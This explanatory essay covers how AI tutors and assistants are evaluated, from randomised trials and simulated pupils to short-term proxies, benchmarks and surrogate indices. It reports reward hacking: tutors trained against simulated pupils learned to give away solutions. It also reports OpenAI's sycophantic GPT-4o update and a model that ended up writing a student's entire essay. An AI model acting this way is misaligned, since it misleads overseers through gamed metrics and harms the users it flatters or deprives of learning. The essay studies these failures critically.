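Weighting the type of message may be good enough in a 20-turn session to discard a clearly bad version before any pupil sees it. But if someone consults an assistant for a year, no weighting scheme will recover the long-term effect from old logs, and money is better spent on a new trial.

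### Randomising every prompt

If logs contain too little random variation, researchers can create it with a micro-randomised trial, which repeatedly randomises what the same person receives. The usual example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. Up to five times a day for six weeks, the trial randomised whether the app sent a suggestion, and the researchers counted the user's steps over the next 30 minutes.

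With 40 users, a trial of that length includes up to 8,400 random draws. The analysis can compare each person's half-hours after a suggestion with their half-hours without one, so stable differences between people in fitness or motivation matter much less. The trial can show whether suggestions work better in the morning, in good weather or in the first week. It doesn't need a value estimate, because the outcome is measured before the next draw.

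A suggestion's immediate effect does not establish the app's effect over a year. If each suggestion adds 30 steps in the next half-hour and the user gets three a day, the app may still add fewer than 90 steps a day, because users may take a shorter walk in the evening if they have already been out. They may also get tired of the messages and delete the app. Because suggestions are assigned at random, every user gets about the same number over six weeks, so at the end there is no group without them to compare with. The random assignment allows an unbiased estimate of how one suggestion on Monday morning affects activity the following Monday. But that suggestion is one of about 35 random draws in the week, and its effect will be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in activity.

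The experiment with NUMI, the mathematics platform in Tennessee, shows that results from the next few minutes can be misleading. A micro-randomised trial that scored each decision by the next few answers would have led evaluators to recommend the mastery rule, although the rule made no detectable difference a week later.

Researchers can measure both long-term and immediate effects by randomising twice. They randomly assign half of the participants to have the app for a year, and within that half they randomise each suggestion. Comparing the two halves shows the app's effect over the year, and the randomisation within the app group shows which suggestions work in the moment. Such a trial takes as long and costs as much as any other year-long trial, and it still can't show which suggestion in March was responsible for a result in December.

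### A Python course in Taipei

Comparing whole policies is often more realistic than crediting single steps, and a large trial in Taiwan did this. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested a tutoring platform in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All students had the same lectures and the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was instructed not to give out answers. A lottery assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard within each of the ten modules. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty. Modules typically had 15 problems, so the algorithm made around 150 choices for each student before the single exam.

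The algorithm needs to know how much a student understands, which nobody can observe directly. Chung and colleagues describe each student in each module by three hidden numbers: c₁ for the initial difficulties that practice can remove, c₂ for the effort that remains after mastery, and τ for the speed of learning. Together these determine the expected effort E, which is roughly the number of serious attempts a student needs to solve a standard problem. It starts at c₁ + c₂, and after each problem it falls towards c₂:

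E(next) = c₂ + (E − c₂) × exp(−τ(1.2 + a))

Here a is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. For a student with c₁ = 3, c₂ = 1 and τ = 0.2 who starts at an expected effort of 4, an easy problem lowers that effort to 3.4 and a very hard one lowers it to 2.3. Harder problems always teach more in this model because Chung and colleagues wrote that assumption into the equation.

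The platform then counts the student's attempts. Some students resubmit after every tiny correction, so a language model reads the submissions and counts only those with a meaningful change to the code. The algorithm keeps a list of possible students, taken from earlier data, with a probability for each. After every problem, it raises the probability of those whose predicted number of attempts fits the observed one. This technique is called a particle filter. Suppose a fast learner (τ = 0.5) and a slow one (τ = 0.1) start out equally likely, with the same c₁ and c₂ as before. If the student solves an easy problem in two attempts, the probability of the fast learner rises from 50 to about 57 per cent. One problem provides little information, so the platform also uses earlier behaviour, including the quality of the student's chats, to improve its first guess.

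To choose the next problem, the algorithm simulates 50 possible sequences of ten problems for each of the four difficulty levels and picks the level with the highest average total reward. It repeats this with updated probabilities after the student solves each problem. The reward measures how closely each problem's difficulty matches the level that Chung and colleagues consider right for a student of that ability, using thresholds they set by hand after a pilot study. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to wait for exam scores, but it relies on expert judgement about what is good for learning. The trial tested whether following that judgement helped students learn.

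The adaptive sequence probably improved exam scores. In a written exam without digital devices, students who had it scored 0.15 SD higher, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.28. The effect is barely significant, and a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 SD or more, so the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. The rest had dropped out, been flagged for cheating or failed other criteria, although Chung and colleagues found no significant difference in attrition between the groups. They equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", whereas Eedi, in its first-year account, equated the same 0.15 SD to three to four months.

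Because the adaptive sequence was assigned by lottery, this gain can be attributed to the sequence as a whole. The trial can't show what the chatbot contributed, because everyone on the platform had it. The researchers also randomised the chatbot's teaching instructions and found no significant differences in exam scores, but they compared only chatbots that withheld answers. Nor does the trial show which of the 150 choices mattered. It also doesn't show whether the language model's count of serious attempts helped, because no group had an adaptive sequence without that count.

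Chung and colleagues suggest that the sequence worked by keeping students engaged. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 0.185 SD to the extra time students spent on the platform and, in a separate calculation, 0.149 SD to their extra attempts. Each figure is about as large as the entire effect, so the two must overlap heavily. Nobody assigned students to work longer, and Chung and colleagues don't claim the figures are necessarily causal. The explanation is plausible because both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students who are already learning well may also stay longer.

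The trial's records can't be used to evaluate other sequences either. The control group followed a fixed sequence and the algorithm chose the sequence for the other group, so there is no random variation from which to calculate useful weights. Chung and colleagues therefore tested alternatives on data from the pilot, where difficulty had been random. They fitted their model to 27 students and ran simulations based on another ten. As they acknowledge, this is a fair test only if their equations describe real learning. A planner that uses the same equations as the simulation has an advantage over planners that don't.

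### Practising on simulated pupils

Simulated pupils solve several of these problems. A developer can create any number of them and have them take the exam immediately. The developer can also reset a pupil to the start of turn 7 and try a different hint, and so observe both potential outcomes. Developers increasingly use language models as simulated pupils to train tutors.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor through conversations with another model that played the pupil. For each mathematics problem they ran eight complete conversations of up to 16 turns. Afterwards the simulated pupil tried the problem several times, and the share of correct answers became the tutor's reward. Other models judged whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving away the solution, and if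 any of them objected, the reward was reduced by a fixed amount. Every message in a conversation got the same credit, based on how that conversation compared with the other seven. A bad message in a good conversation therefore counted as good, and only the large number of conversations could correct this.

On 500 new problems, the results depended heavily on the penalty:

| Tutor | Rise in the simulated pupil's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
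|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained without penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The tutor that raised the success rate most told the pupil the solution in nine conversations out of ten. This worked because of a fault in the simulated exam, where the simulated pupil can still see the conversation and can give the solution without understanding it. A real pupil takes the exam without the transcript. The penalty corrects the fault that the researchers anticipated, but a tutor can also exploit the simulation in ways that no judge checks for.

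LearnLM's low score is another reason for caution. In the trial at UK schools, pupils helped by LearnLM solved slightly more new problems than those who had human tutors alone. The two settings are too different to compare directly, but a developer who relied on the simulated success rate would have ranked LearnLM below the untrained model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that they used only one simulated pupil, that nobody has validated the results with real students, and that measuring true learning would require a delayed test.

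A simulated exam can also follow each message. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to choose messages that a model predicted the pupil would answer correctly. The average predicted chance of a correct reply was 65 per cent for their tutor, 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 45 per cent for human tutors. Their tutor scored higher mainly because it set more manageable tasks. In one example, a pupil struggles to work out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen, and the tutor asks for 50 divided by 2. That may be a sensible next step, but an easier question gets more correct answers even if the pupil learns nothing from it.

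The prediction model had an AUC of 0.76, which means that, given one correct and one incorrect reply, it assigns the higher chance to the correct one 76 per cent of the time. In the conversations used to test it, people played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the pupils, so the AUC measures how well the model predicts GPT-3.5's imitation of a child. Scarlatos and colleagues also asked two university students to rank messages by how likely they were to get a correct reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the students' rankings agreed with the prediction model's at 0.08 and with each other's at 0.06. Both students' rankings favoured the new tutor on average, but they agreed too little with each other to confirm that the predictions are right.

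*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* points out that a tutor that looks only one turn ahead also has an incentive to give answers away. Its method condenses the conversation into a short description of the pupil and learns a long-term policy for choosing broad kinds of action. This improved long-term outcomes by 50 per cent over tutors guided only by prompts. But the pupils were again language models, and planning further ahead doesn't make a simulation more accurate.

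It is easy to work out how a simulated pupil's errors affect a comparison. Suppose tutor A really adds 5 points to exam scores and tutor B adds 3. The simulation overstates A's gain by 1 point and B's by 6, because B gives more away. The simulated gains are 6 and 9:

9 − 6 = (3 − 5) + (6 − 1) = 3

The true difference is 2 points in favour of A, but the simulation shows 3 points in favour of B. Simulating a million more conversations would not correct this error. If the simulation had overstated both gains by the same amount, the errors would have cancelled out, so a simulated pupil can be unrealistic and still rank tutors correctly. Training makes equal errors less likely, because it pushes the tutor towards any behaviour the simulation rewards, even by mistake.

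A developer can check for this by having the simulation predict the results of past trials with real students. The Turkish experiment, where students did worse in the exam after practising with GPT-4, would be a good one to start with. If simulated students do better after such practice, the developer shouldn't use them to decide how much help a tutor should give.

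## Short-term measures and what they miss

Once real people use a tutor or an assistant, its developer no longer has to rely on simulated users. The developer can record what people think of it, how long they stay, whether they solve the task in front of them and whether they act on its advice, and can have experts or other models grade the conversations. These measures are available within minutes or weeks, but they are all proxies for a long-term outcome that nobody has seen yet, and each leaves out different effects.

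### What users think

Developers can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every chatbot reply, ask users which of two replies they prefer, or send a questionnaire at the end of a course. These ratings need no answer key, so developers can collect them on a conversation about a divorce as easily as on an algebra lesson. Ratings also reveal obvious failures. OpenAI notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

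Learning is harder to rate, because people are poor judges of how much they have learned. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared lectures in introductory physics at Harvard with classes in which students worked on problems themselves. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. Working out a problem takes effort, and students can easily mistake that effort for a sign that they don't understand. The same mistake may explain the mediocre rating of Estonia's school app.

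*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compares professors' ratings with their students' results in later courses at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigned students to professors, so good students couldn't choose the popular professors. Students then had to take a fixed sequence of follow-on courses, so weak students couldn't avoid those courses and drop out of the data.

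Carrell and West found that students whose professors got good results in the first mathematics course did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Good student evaluations went with good results in the current course but predicted later results poorly. In mathematics and science, students of senior and experienced professors tended to do worse at first and better later. One possible explanation is that some professors taught closely to the exam while others spent time on ideas that later courses build on.

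*Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, a blog post on the study of over 10,000 students, describes the negative correlation between first and later results as small, so a professor with good first-year results is not necessarily a bad choice. But an academy that promoted people for those results would have gained nothing in the later courses, and might have lost a little. Even a supervised exam at the end of a course, a far better measure than a star rating, can favor professors whose students do worse later.

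Ratings also come only from users who choose to answer. In the classroom trial of LearnLM, Google's model for tutoring, 27 of the 165 students filled in the final survey. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that students who chatted with a tutor rated the help 3.9 out of 5, and those who got fixed hints rated it 3.6. The margins of error were far too wide to distinguish the two ratings, although the tutors corrected many more mistakes than the hints did.

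Only the user rates the assistant, so a five-star rating for advice to confront someone doesn't reflect how that advice affects the person confronted.

### How long they stay

Engagement measures include minutes of use, messages sent, return visits and cancelled subscriptions. Software logs them automatically for every user, including those who never answer surveys. They help identify products that people use too little for them to have much effect. For example, a tutor that pupils seldom consult, like Khanmigo in Tennessee, is unlikely to teach them much.

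High use is hard to interpret. A person may return to an assistant because it helped or because they can no longer manage without it, and the log looks the same in both cases. Good advice can also reduce use, since someone who asked about a quarrel has no reason to continue the conversation once it is resolved. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google, calls for longer studies of chatbot users. It cites recommender systems as a warning, because algorithms that aim for immediate engagement can foster addictive use at the expense of people's well-being.

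A usage log also doesn't record what the user would have done instead. Forty minutes with a chatbot may replace scrolling through social media, a phone call to a friend, or sleep. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, the researchers had to use a questionnaire to find out that heavy users socialised less.

### Getting the answer right with help

An obvious measure of an AI tutor is whether pupils solve the problem they are working on. The platform can score this within seconds, and a tutor whose pupils keep failing to solve problems is probably teaching badly. But pupils solve these problems with the tutor's help, so their success doesn't show what they could do alone.

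The best-known demonstration is the experiment at a Turkish high school, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised without AI. Others had "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group had "GPT Tutor", which gave hints but did not directly give the answer. All of them later took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, the results were:

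| | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

These are relative changes. If students without AI had solved 20 of 100 practice problems, those with GPT Base would have solved about 30 and those with GPT Tutor about 45. If the students without AI had then scored 50 on the exam, those who had used GPT Base would have scored about 41.5.

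Bastani and colleagues attribute the loss to students using GPT Base as a crutch during practice. The restrictions in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm but didn't produce a benefit. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practised on their own scored as well on the test as those who had the restricted tutor. Solving more than twice as many problems in practice therefore didn't improve what students could do without help.

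The practice scores ranked the two AI tutors correctly, so a developer using them to choose between the two versions would have picked the better one. That may have been luck, since two tutors are too few to establish a pattern. The same scores would have badly misled a school deciding whether to buy either version.

Asking the students how much they had learned wouldn't have corrected the misleading impression from their practice scores. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Ratings and practice scores would both have overstated learning, because getting the right answer with help raises both. Evaluators should therefore be careful about treating several favourable proxies as independent confirmation.

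The problem may extend well beyond one school. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed. One of the paper's researchers fears that students are letting AI do their thinking in writing and science as well as in mathematical word problems.

### From the same question to the next topic

The LearnLM trial is useful here because it measured success at three distances from the help. It ran for seven weeks in 2025 with students aged 13 to 15. A student who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a fixed hint written for that particular mistake, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor could change them. The platform then showed the student the same question again, followed if necessary by another question on the topic, and afterwards moved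 on to the next unit. The success rates were:

| | Fixed hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 93.0 per cent in the first row shows that a chat with LearnLM helps students correct a mistake much more reliably than a fixed hint does, but they may not have understood the mathematics. The question had four options and the student had just learned that one was wrong, so a blind guess among the others would succeed a third of the time. The student had also just discussed the same question with the tutor. Because both kinds of tutor scored above 90 per cent, there was little room to detect which was better.

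On the next unit, the human tutors' lead over fixed hints fell from 25.8 percentage points to 4.5, and LearnLM's fell from 27.6 to 10.0. Some of this drop is natural, since help with one topic should matter less for another. Still, someone who saw only the first row would greatly overestimate how much tutoring helped students on the next unit.

The third row is the best evidence that students could apply what they had learned to something new. On that measure, LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 per cent. This is promising, but it covers only the next unit in a sequence, which comes much sooner than next year's exam.

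The trial couldn't have measured a lasting difference between LearnLM and human tutors, even with a longer follow-up. The researchers randomly assigned either LearnLM or a human tutor to each session, so the same student might get both over the course of the study. As with the walking suggestions in HeartSteps, this helped to measure immediate effects but left no separate groups to compare at the end. The researchers acknowledge that to measure lasting effects, they would have to keep each student with one kind of support for the whole study.

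The supervisors' edits point to another effect that measures of immediate success miss. Supervisors sent 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. When they made changes, the most common reason was pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. Some of these questions came after the student had the right answer and were meant to check whether the student knew why it was right. A developer who judged the tutor only by whether students corrected their mistakes would see such questions as wasted time. But students may well do some of their learning by answering them, provided they don't give up in frustration.

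### Whether people take the advice

Most personal advice has no correct answer to check, so an evaluator may ask users a few weeks later whether they followed it. This question is easy to ask and covers what happened outside the conversation. But the UK trial of GPT-4o showed that most people can follow an assistant's advice and be no better off than if they had chatted about hobbies.

Compliance measures how much influence an assistant has, and influence is only as good as the advice. Take an assistant whose advice improves a user's life by 1 point in 80 per cent of cases and makes it worse by 6 points in the other 20 per cent. The average effect on people who follow it is:

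0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4

If 40 out of 100 users follow the advice, they lose 16 points in total. If the developer makes the assistant more persuasive and 75 follow it, they lose 30 points, so compliance and harm both nearly double.

A yes-or-no question gives the same weight to trying a new recipe and leaving a job. An evaluator could instead ask users what they did, whether they could undo it and who else it affected. If users agree, the evaluator could also contact some of the other people affected.

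### Grading the conversation

A rubric is a list of things that a good reply should or shouldn't do, such as asking pupils to explain their reasoning or suggesting a visit to a doctor when symptoms are serious. Experts can apply it to a sample of conversations, and a language model can apply it to thousands overnight. Unlike a user rating, a rubric can include qualities that users don't notice or don't like.

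Scores on a rubric and on a test of learning sometimes improve together. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests messages to human tutors, with 1,000 primary school pupils. Tutors who had the tool were 10 percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and their pupils were 4 points more likely to master the topic. This is encouraging for rubrics that reward such questions. But the tool changed other things about the tutoring too, so the trial doesn't show that the questions caused the gain. Mastering a topic is also a short-term result.

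Experts often disagree about whether a conversation meets a rubric. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), four or five experts graded the same conversations on each of four criteria. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict in 44 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the criterion. They agreed least about whether a model had given a learner the right kind of step-by-step support, which evaluators of tutors need to know.

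The language model that graded the full benchmark agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. That figure is respectable, but it measures whether the grader recognised a behaviour. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the behaviour was good for anyone. A finished outline may help a nurse who is late with a report but deprive a student of needed practice, even if the two conversations are nearly identical.

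### When the measure becomes the target

A proxy can work well for years and then stop working when a developer starts to train on it. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is a clear public example. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

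OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks several of the changes may have had this effect only in combination, although each had looked beneficial alone.

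A small invented example shows how that can happen. A user describes a quarrel. Reply A questions the user's version of events, and reply B agrees with it. The primary signal gives A 1.00 and B 0.80, while 60 per cent of users would give a thumbs-up to A and 70 per cent to B. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the share of thumbs-up, training favours A as long as:

1.00 − 0.80 > w × (0.70 − 0.60)

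At the starting value of w = 1, reply A wins by 0.20 to 0.10. One team raises w to 1.5, and A still wins, by 0.20 to 0.15. Another team leaves w at 1 but changes the primary signal so that its gap between the replies shrinks to 0.12, and A wins by 0.12 to 0.10. Each team tests its own change and finds nothing wrong. But when the company combines the two changes, the comparison becomes 0.12 to 0.15, and training starts to favour the reply that agrees with the user.

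OpenAI tested the combined update before release. The update did well on the company's standard sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But thumbs-up ratings are among the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests, so part of the test measured what the model had just been trained to increase. A model trained to please users will please those in the test whether or not it helps them. Some expert testers, whose view was more independent, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision wrong. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy.

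An A/B test is also too small to rule out rare, serious harm. If something doesn't happen to any of n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its test, but if it had 10,000 people and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so that rate would mean serious harm to 150,000 people. The calculation assumes the test would detect every case, but it could miss some, because a person in a crisis may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that makes things worse.

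In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but it would do less about dependence, because people may be satisfied for years with an assistant they can't do without. The later changes are more promising. OpenAI committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. These checks are valuable as long as nobody trains on them, but such tests detect only faults that somebody has thought of.

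### Benchmarks for the effect on people

Several groups have recently tried to build tests of how a model affects its users, and ImpactBench is the broadest. To build it, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues turned 26 sets of criteria into 809 metrics for behaviour that a model should show or avoid. For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user in every version, in a conversation of up to six turns with each of ten models, which produced 48,540 conversations.

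The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of tests and avoided the undesired behaviour in 53.1 per cent. They did especially badly on learning and skill development, where the rates were 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay.

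These percentages don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instructed the simulated users to push the models towards failure. Some criteria may also be too strict. All ten models failed every test for undesired behaviour on one group of metrics about intruding on people's planning, and the researchers want to check this result before attributing it to the models. Models avoided inviting the user to continue or return in only 1.7 per cent of the relevant tests. Either all the models have a serious fault, or the criterion counts ordinary politeness as a failure.

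*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 969 opening messages, 322 taken directly from people's chats with ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from such messages. A judge model checks the replies against nine rules, including that an assistant shouldn't flatter users, claim human experiences or offer itself as a replacement for human company. Huang and colleagues chose messages that had led older models to break the rules, so the violation rates don't show how often models break them in ordinary use.

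Some companies have improved quickly on this benchmark. Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3 per cent of checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, did so in 13.8 per cent. The messages had been public since May 2026, so a developer could have trained on them. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues had kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 also had the lowest violation rate on those, at 20.1 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 24.0 per cent. These results are good evidence that the two models learned more than the answers to the public test, but they aren't evidence that the models' users are better off. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behaviour linked to risk, not as demonstrated harm.

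### From a score to a person's life

ImpactBench's public website presents its results as an "AI Nutrition Label". In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− for "Overall Impact" and an F for promoting learning. A label on a packet of crisps lists the salt, and separate research has established what salt does to blood pressure. A grade for "impact" needs the same kind of research, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't provide it. They write that passing a test for supporting users' independence doesn't show that users become more independent.

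Research supports some of the criteria. The Turkish experiment supports a rule against doing students' work for them, because students whose tutor withheld the answers avoided most of the drop in exam performance. That evidence comes from mathematics and a 2023 model, but the mechanism is simple enough that it probably applies to newer models.

The evidence is much weaker for rules against warmth. In the month-long trial mentioned earlier, AI that sought a relationship with its users had almost exactly the same effect on their emotional health as AI that avoided one. A company therefore can't assume its users will feel better because its model breaks fewer of these rules, though pet names and professed feelings could still harm some users or do harm in the long run. For the rule that an assistant shouldn't say "we" as if it were human, Huang and colleagues cite research on users' trust and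 expectations, which are further removed from harm than emotional health is.

The most direct way to find out how an AI's behaviour affects users over time is to randomly assign users to models with or without that behaviour and follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite a three-week study of this kind, in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked at how a sycophantic AI affected the way people saw their relationships. A few such trials, using models that differ widely on one criterion, would improve these benchmarks more than adding many more criteria.

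Six-turn conversations also can't show patterns that develop over time. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In a single conversation, this may be curiosity about the subject, but spread over ten weekly conversations it may be a sign of serious trouble, even though the number of messages is about the same. They call for ways to measure how people change, records that cover long periods, and training methods that use both. They acknowledge obstacles, including that companies own most chat logs and that simulated users become unrealistic as conversations get longer.

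One proposal from Mitchell and colleagues is to estimate a user's psychological state from what the user writes and use the estimate as a training reward. This could repeat the mistake of the GPT-4o update. They warn that people may not express their distress in words, so its absence from the text proves little. Training on the estimate would make this problem worse, because an assistant could raise its reward by steering lonely users away from talking about loneliness without making them any less lonely.

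### What fast measures are good for

Proxies are still worth using despite these problems. A developer with fifty versions of a tutor can't run a full trial of each. By the formula given earlier, detecting an effect of 0.15 SD takes about 700 pupils per group, so fifty versions and a control group would need 35,700 pupils. If quick tests first reduce the fifty to three, the trial needs 2,800.

Proxies work best for catching gross faults. After the LearnLM trial, tutors reviewed every message they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors and no harmful content, out of 3,617 drafts in total. If the model had been teaching false mathematics, this check would have revealed it without an exam. GPT-4o's sycophancy was also visible in its replies. OpenAI saw that something was wrong after only about two days of monitoring how people used the update and what they said about it. User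 feedback had misled the company before the release, but it helped the company correct its mistake afterwards, when far more people were using the model and staff were looking for problems.

Failing a short-term test is more informative than passing it. A tutor that gets facts wrong, or a companion that discourages a sick user from seeing a doctor, shouldn't be released whatever its other merits. But a tutor that makes no errors may still teach very little. It therefore makes sense to use quick tests to reject versions with faults that are harmful in themselves, but not to rank the rest. A developer who kept only the three highest-rated tutors might discard the one that makes pupils think.

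Evaluators can also choose proxies that are closer to the outcome. For an AI tutor, they can give pupils a short test a few weeks later, without AI, on problems the pupils haven't seen. For an assistant, they can ask users what they have stopped doing since they began using it, and how they cope on a day without it. Such measures cost more than a thumbs-up button but far less than a ten-year study. They are still proxies, and evaluators need data on both the early measure and the late outcome to know how well one predicts the other. But in Turkey, where practice scores rose by 48 per cent with AI, an exam without AI was enough to reveal a loss.

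## Testing whether a short-term measure predicts the long-term result

An evaluator with an early measure and a late outcome for the same people can check whether the two are correlated. Suppose pupils with high homework marks at 15 tend to earn more at 30. This correlation doesn't show that an AI tutor that raises homework marks will also raise earnings, because the pupils in the data got their marks without the tutor. Medicine has a well-known case of this mistaken inference, in which drugs improved the short-term measure but killed patients.

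### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether these drugs saved lives. It admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed in an initial test, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

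This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the treatment does harm. The drugs in CAST probably did harm because they could themselves set off a fatal heart rhythm. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) mention a similar case in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*. Some hormone replacement therapies lower LDL cholesterol, which usually goes with less heart disease, but increase heart disease in other ways.

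In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a condition that rules out such cases. Write W for the treatment (1 for people who get it and 0 for the others), S for the surrogate and Y for the long-term outcome. The Prentice criterion is:

Y ⊥ W | S

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Under the criterion, once we know a person's surrogate value, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome. Suppose 10 per cent of patients with many extra heartbeats die within a year, and 4 per cent of patients with few. If the criterion holds, these rates are the same with and without the drug, so a drug that moves every patient from the first group to the second cuts their death rate from 10 to 4 per cent. The drugs in CAST suppressed extra beats but raised the death rate, so the criterion can't have held.

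A correlation between extra beats and deaths in untreated patients can't show that the criterion is met, because it doesn't show whether the relationship stays the same under treatment. To check that, researchers need data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same patients. They therefore have to follow patients long enough to count deaths in at least one trial before they can rely on the surrogate instead in the next.

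### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several, called surrogates, into a prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs two datasets. The data from the new trial show who got the treatment, along with each person's surrogates and background (X), such as age and earlier test scores, but the long-term outcome is still years away. Older data on other people include their background, surrogates and long-term outcome, but not whether they got the treatment.

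From the older records, the evaluator learns the average outcome of people with surrogates s and background x:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The evaluator calculates it for everyone in the new trial and compares the averages of the two groups:

effect = E[h(S, X) | W = 1] − E[h(S, X) | W = 0]

If h is linear, this means multiplying the effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight and adding the results. Suppose that in the older records each extra point in mathematics is associated with 60 dollars more in later yearly earnings, and each extra point in reading with 40 dollars more. A tutor that adds 5 points in mathematics and 2 in reading then has a predicted effect of 5 × 60 + 2 × 40 = 380 dollars a year.

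The method rests on three assumptions. In the table, P records whether a person belongs to the trial or to the older records.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery decides who in the trial gets the treatment | W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1) |
| Surrogacy | Among people in the trial with the same surrogates and background, treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome | W ⊥ Y, given S and X |
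| Comparability | People with the same surrogates and background have the same pattern of outcomes in the trial and in the older records | P ⊥ Y, given S and X |

Each assumption justifies one step. Because of the lottery, the average outcome if everyone had the treatment equals the average among those who got it. We can calculate that average by first averaging over people with the same surrogates and background:

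E[Y(1)] = E[Y | W = 1] = E[ E[Y | S, X, W = 1] | W = 1 ]

Under surrogacy, we can drop W = 1 from the inner average. Comparability then lets us take that average from the older records, where it equals h(S, X), so the right-hand side becomes E[h(S, X) | W = 1]. The same steps work for the control group, and subtracting the control result from the treatment result gives the formula for the effect.

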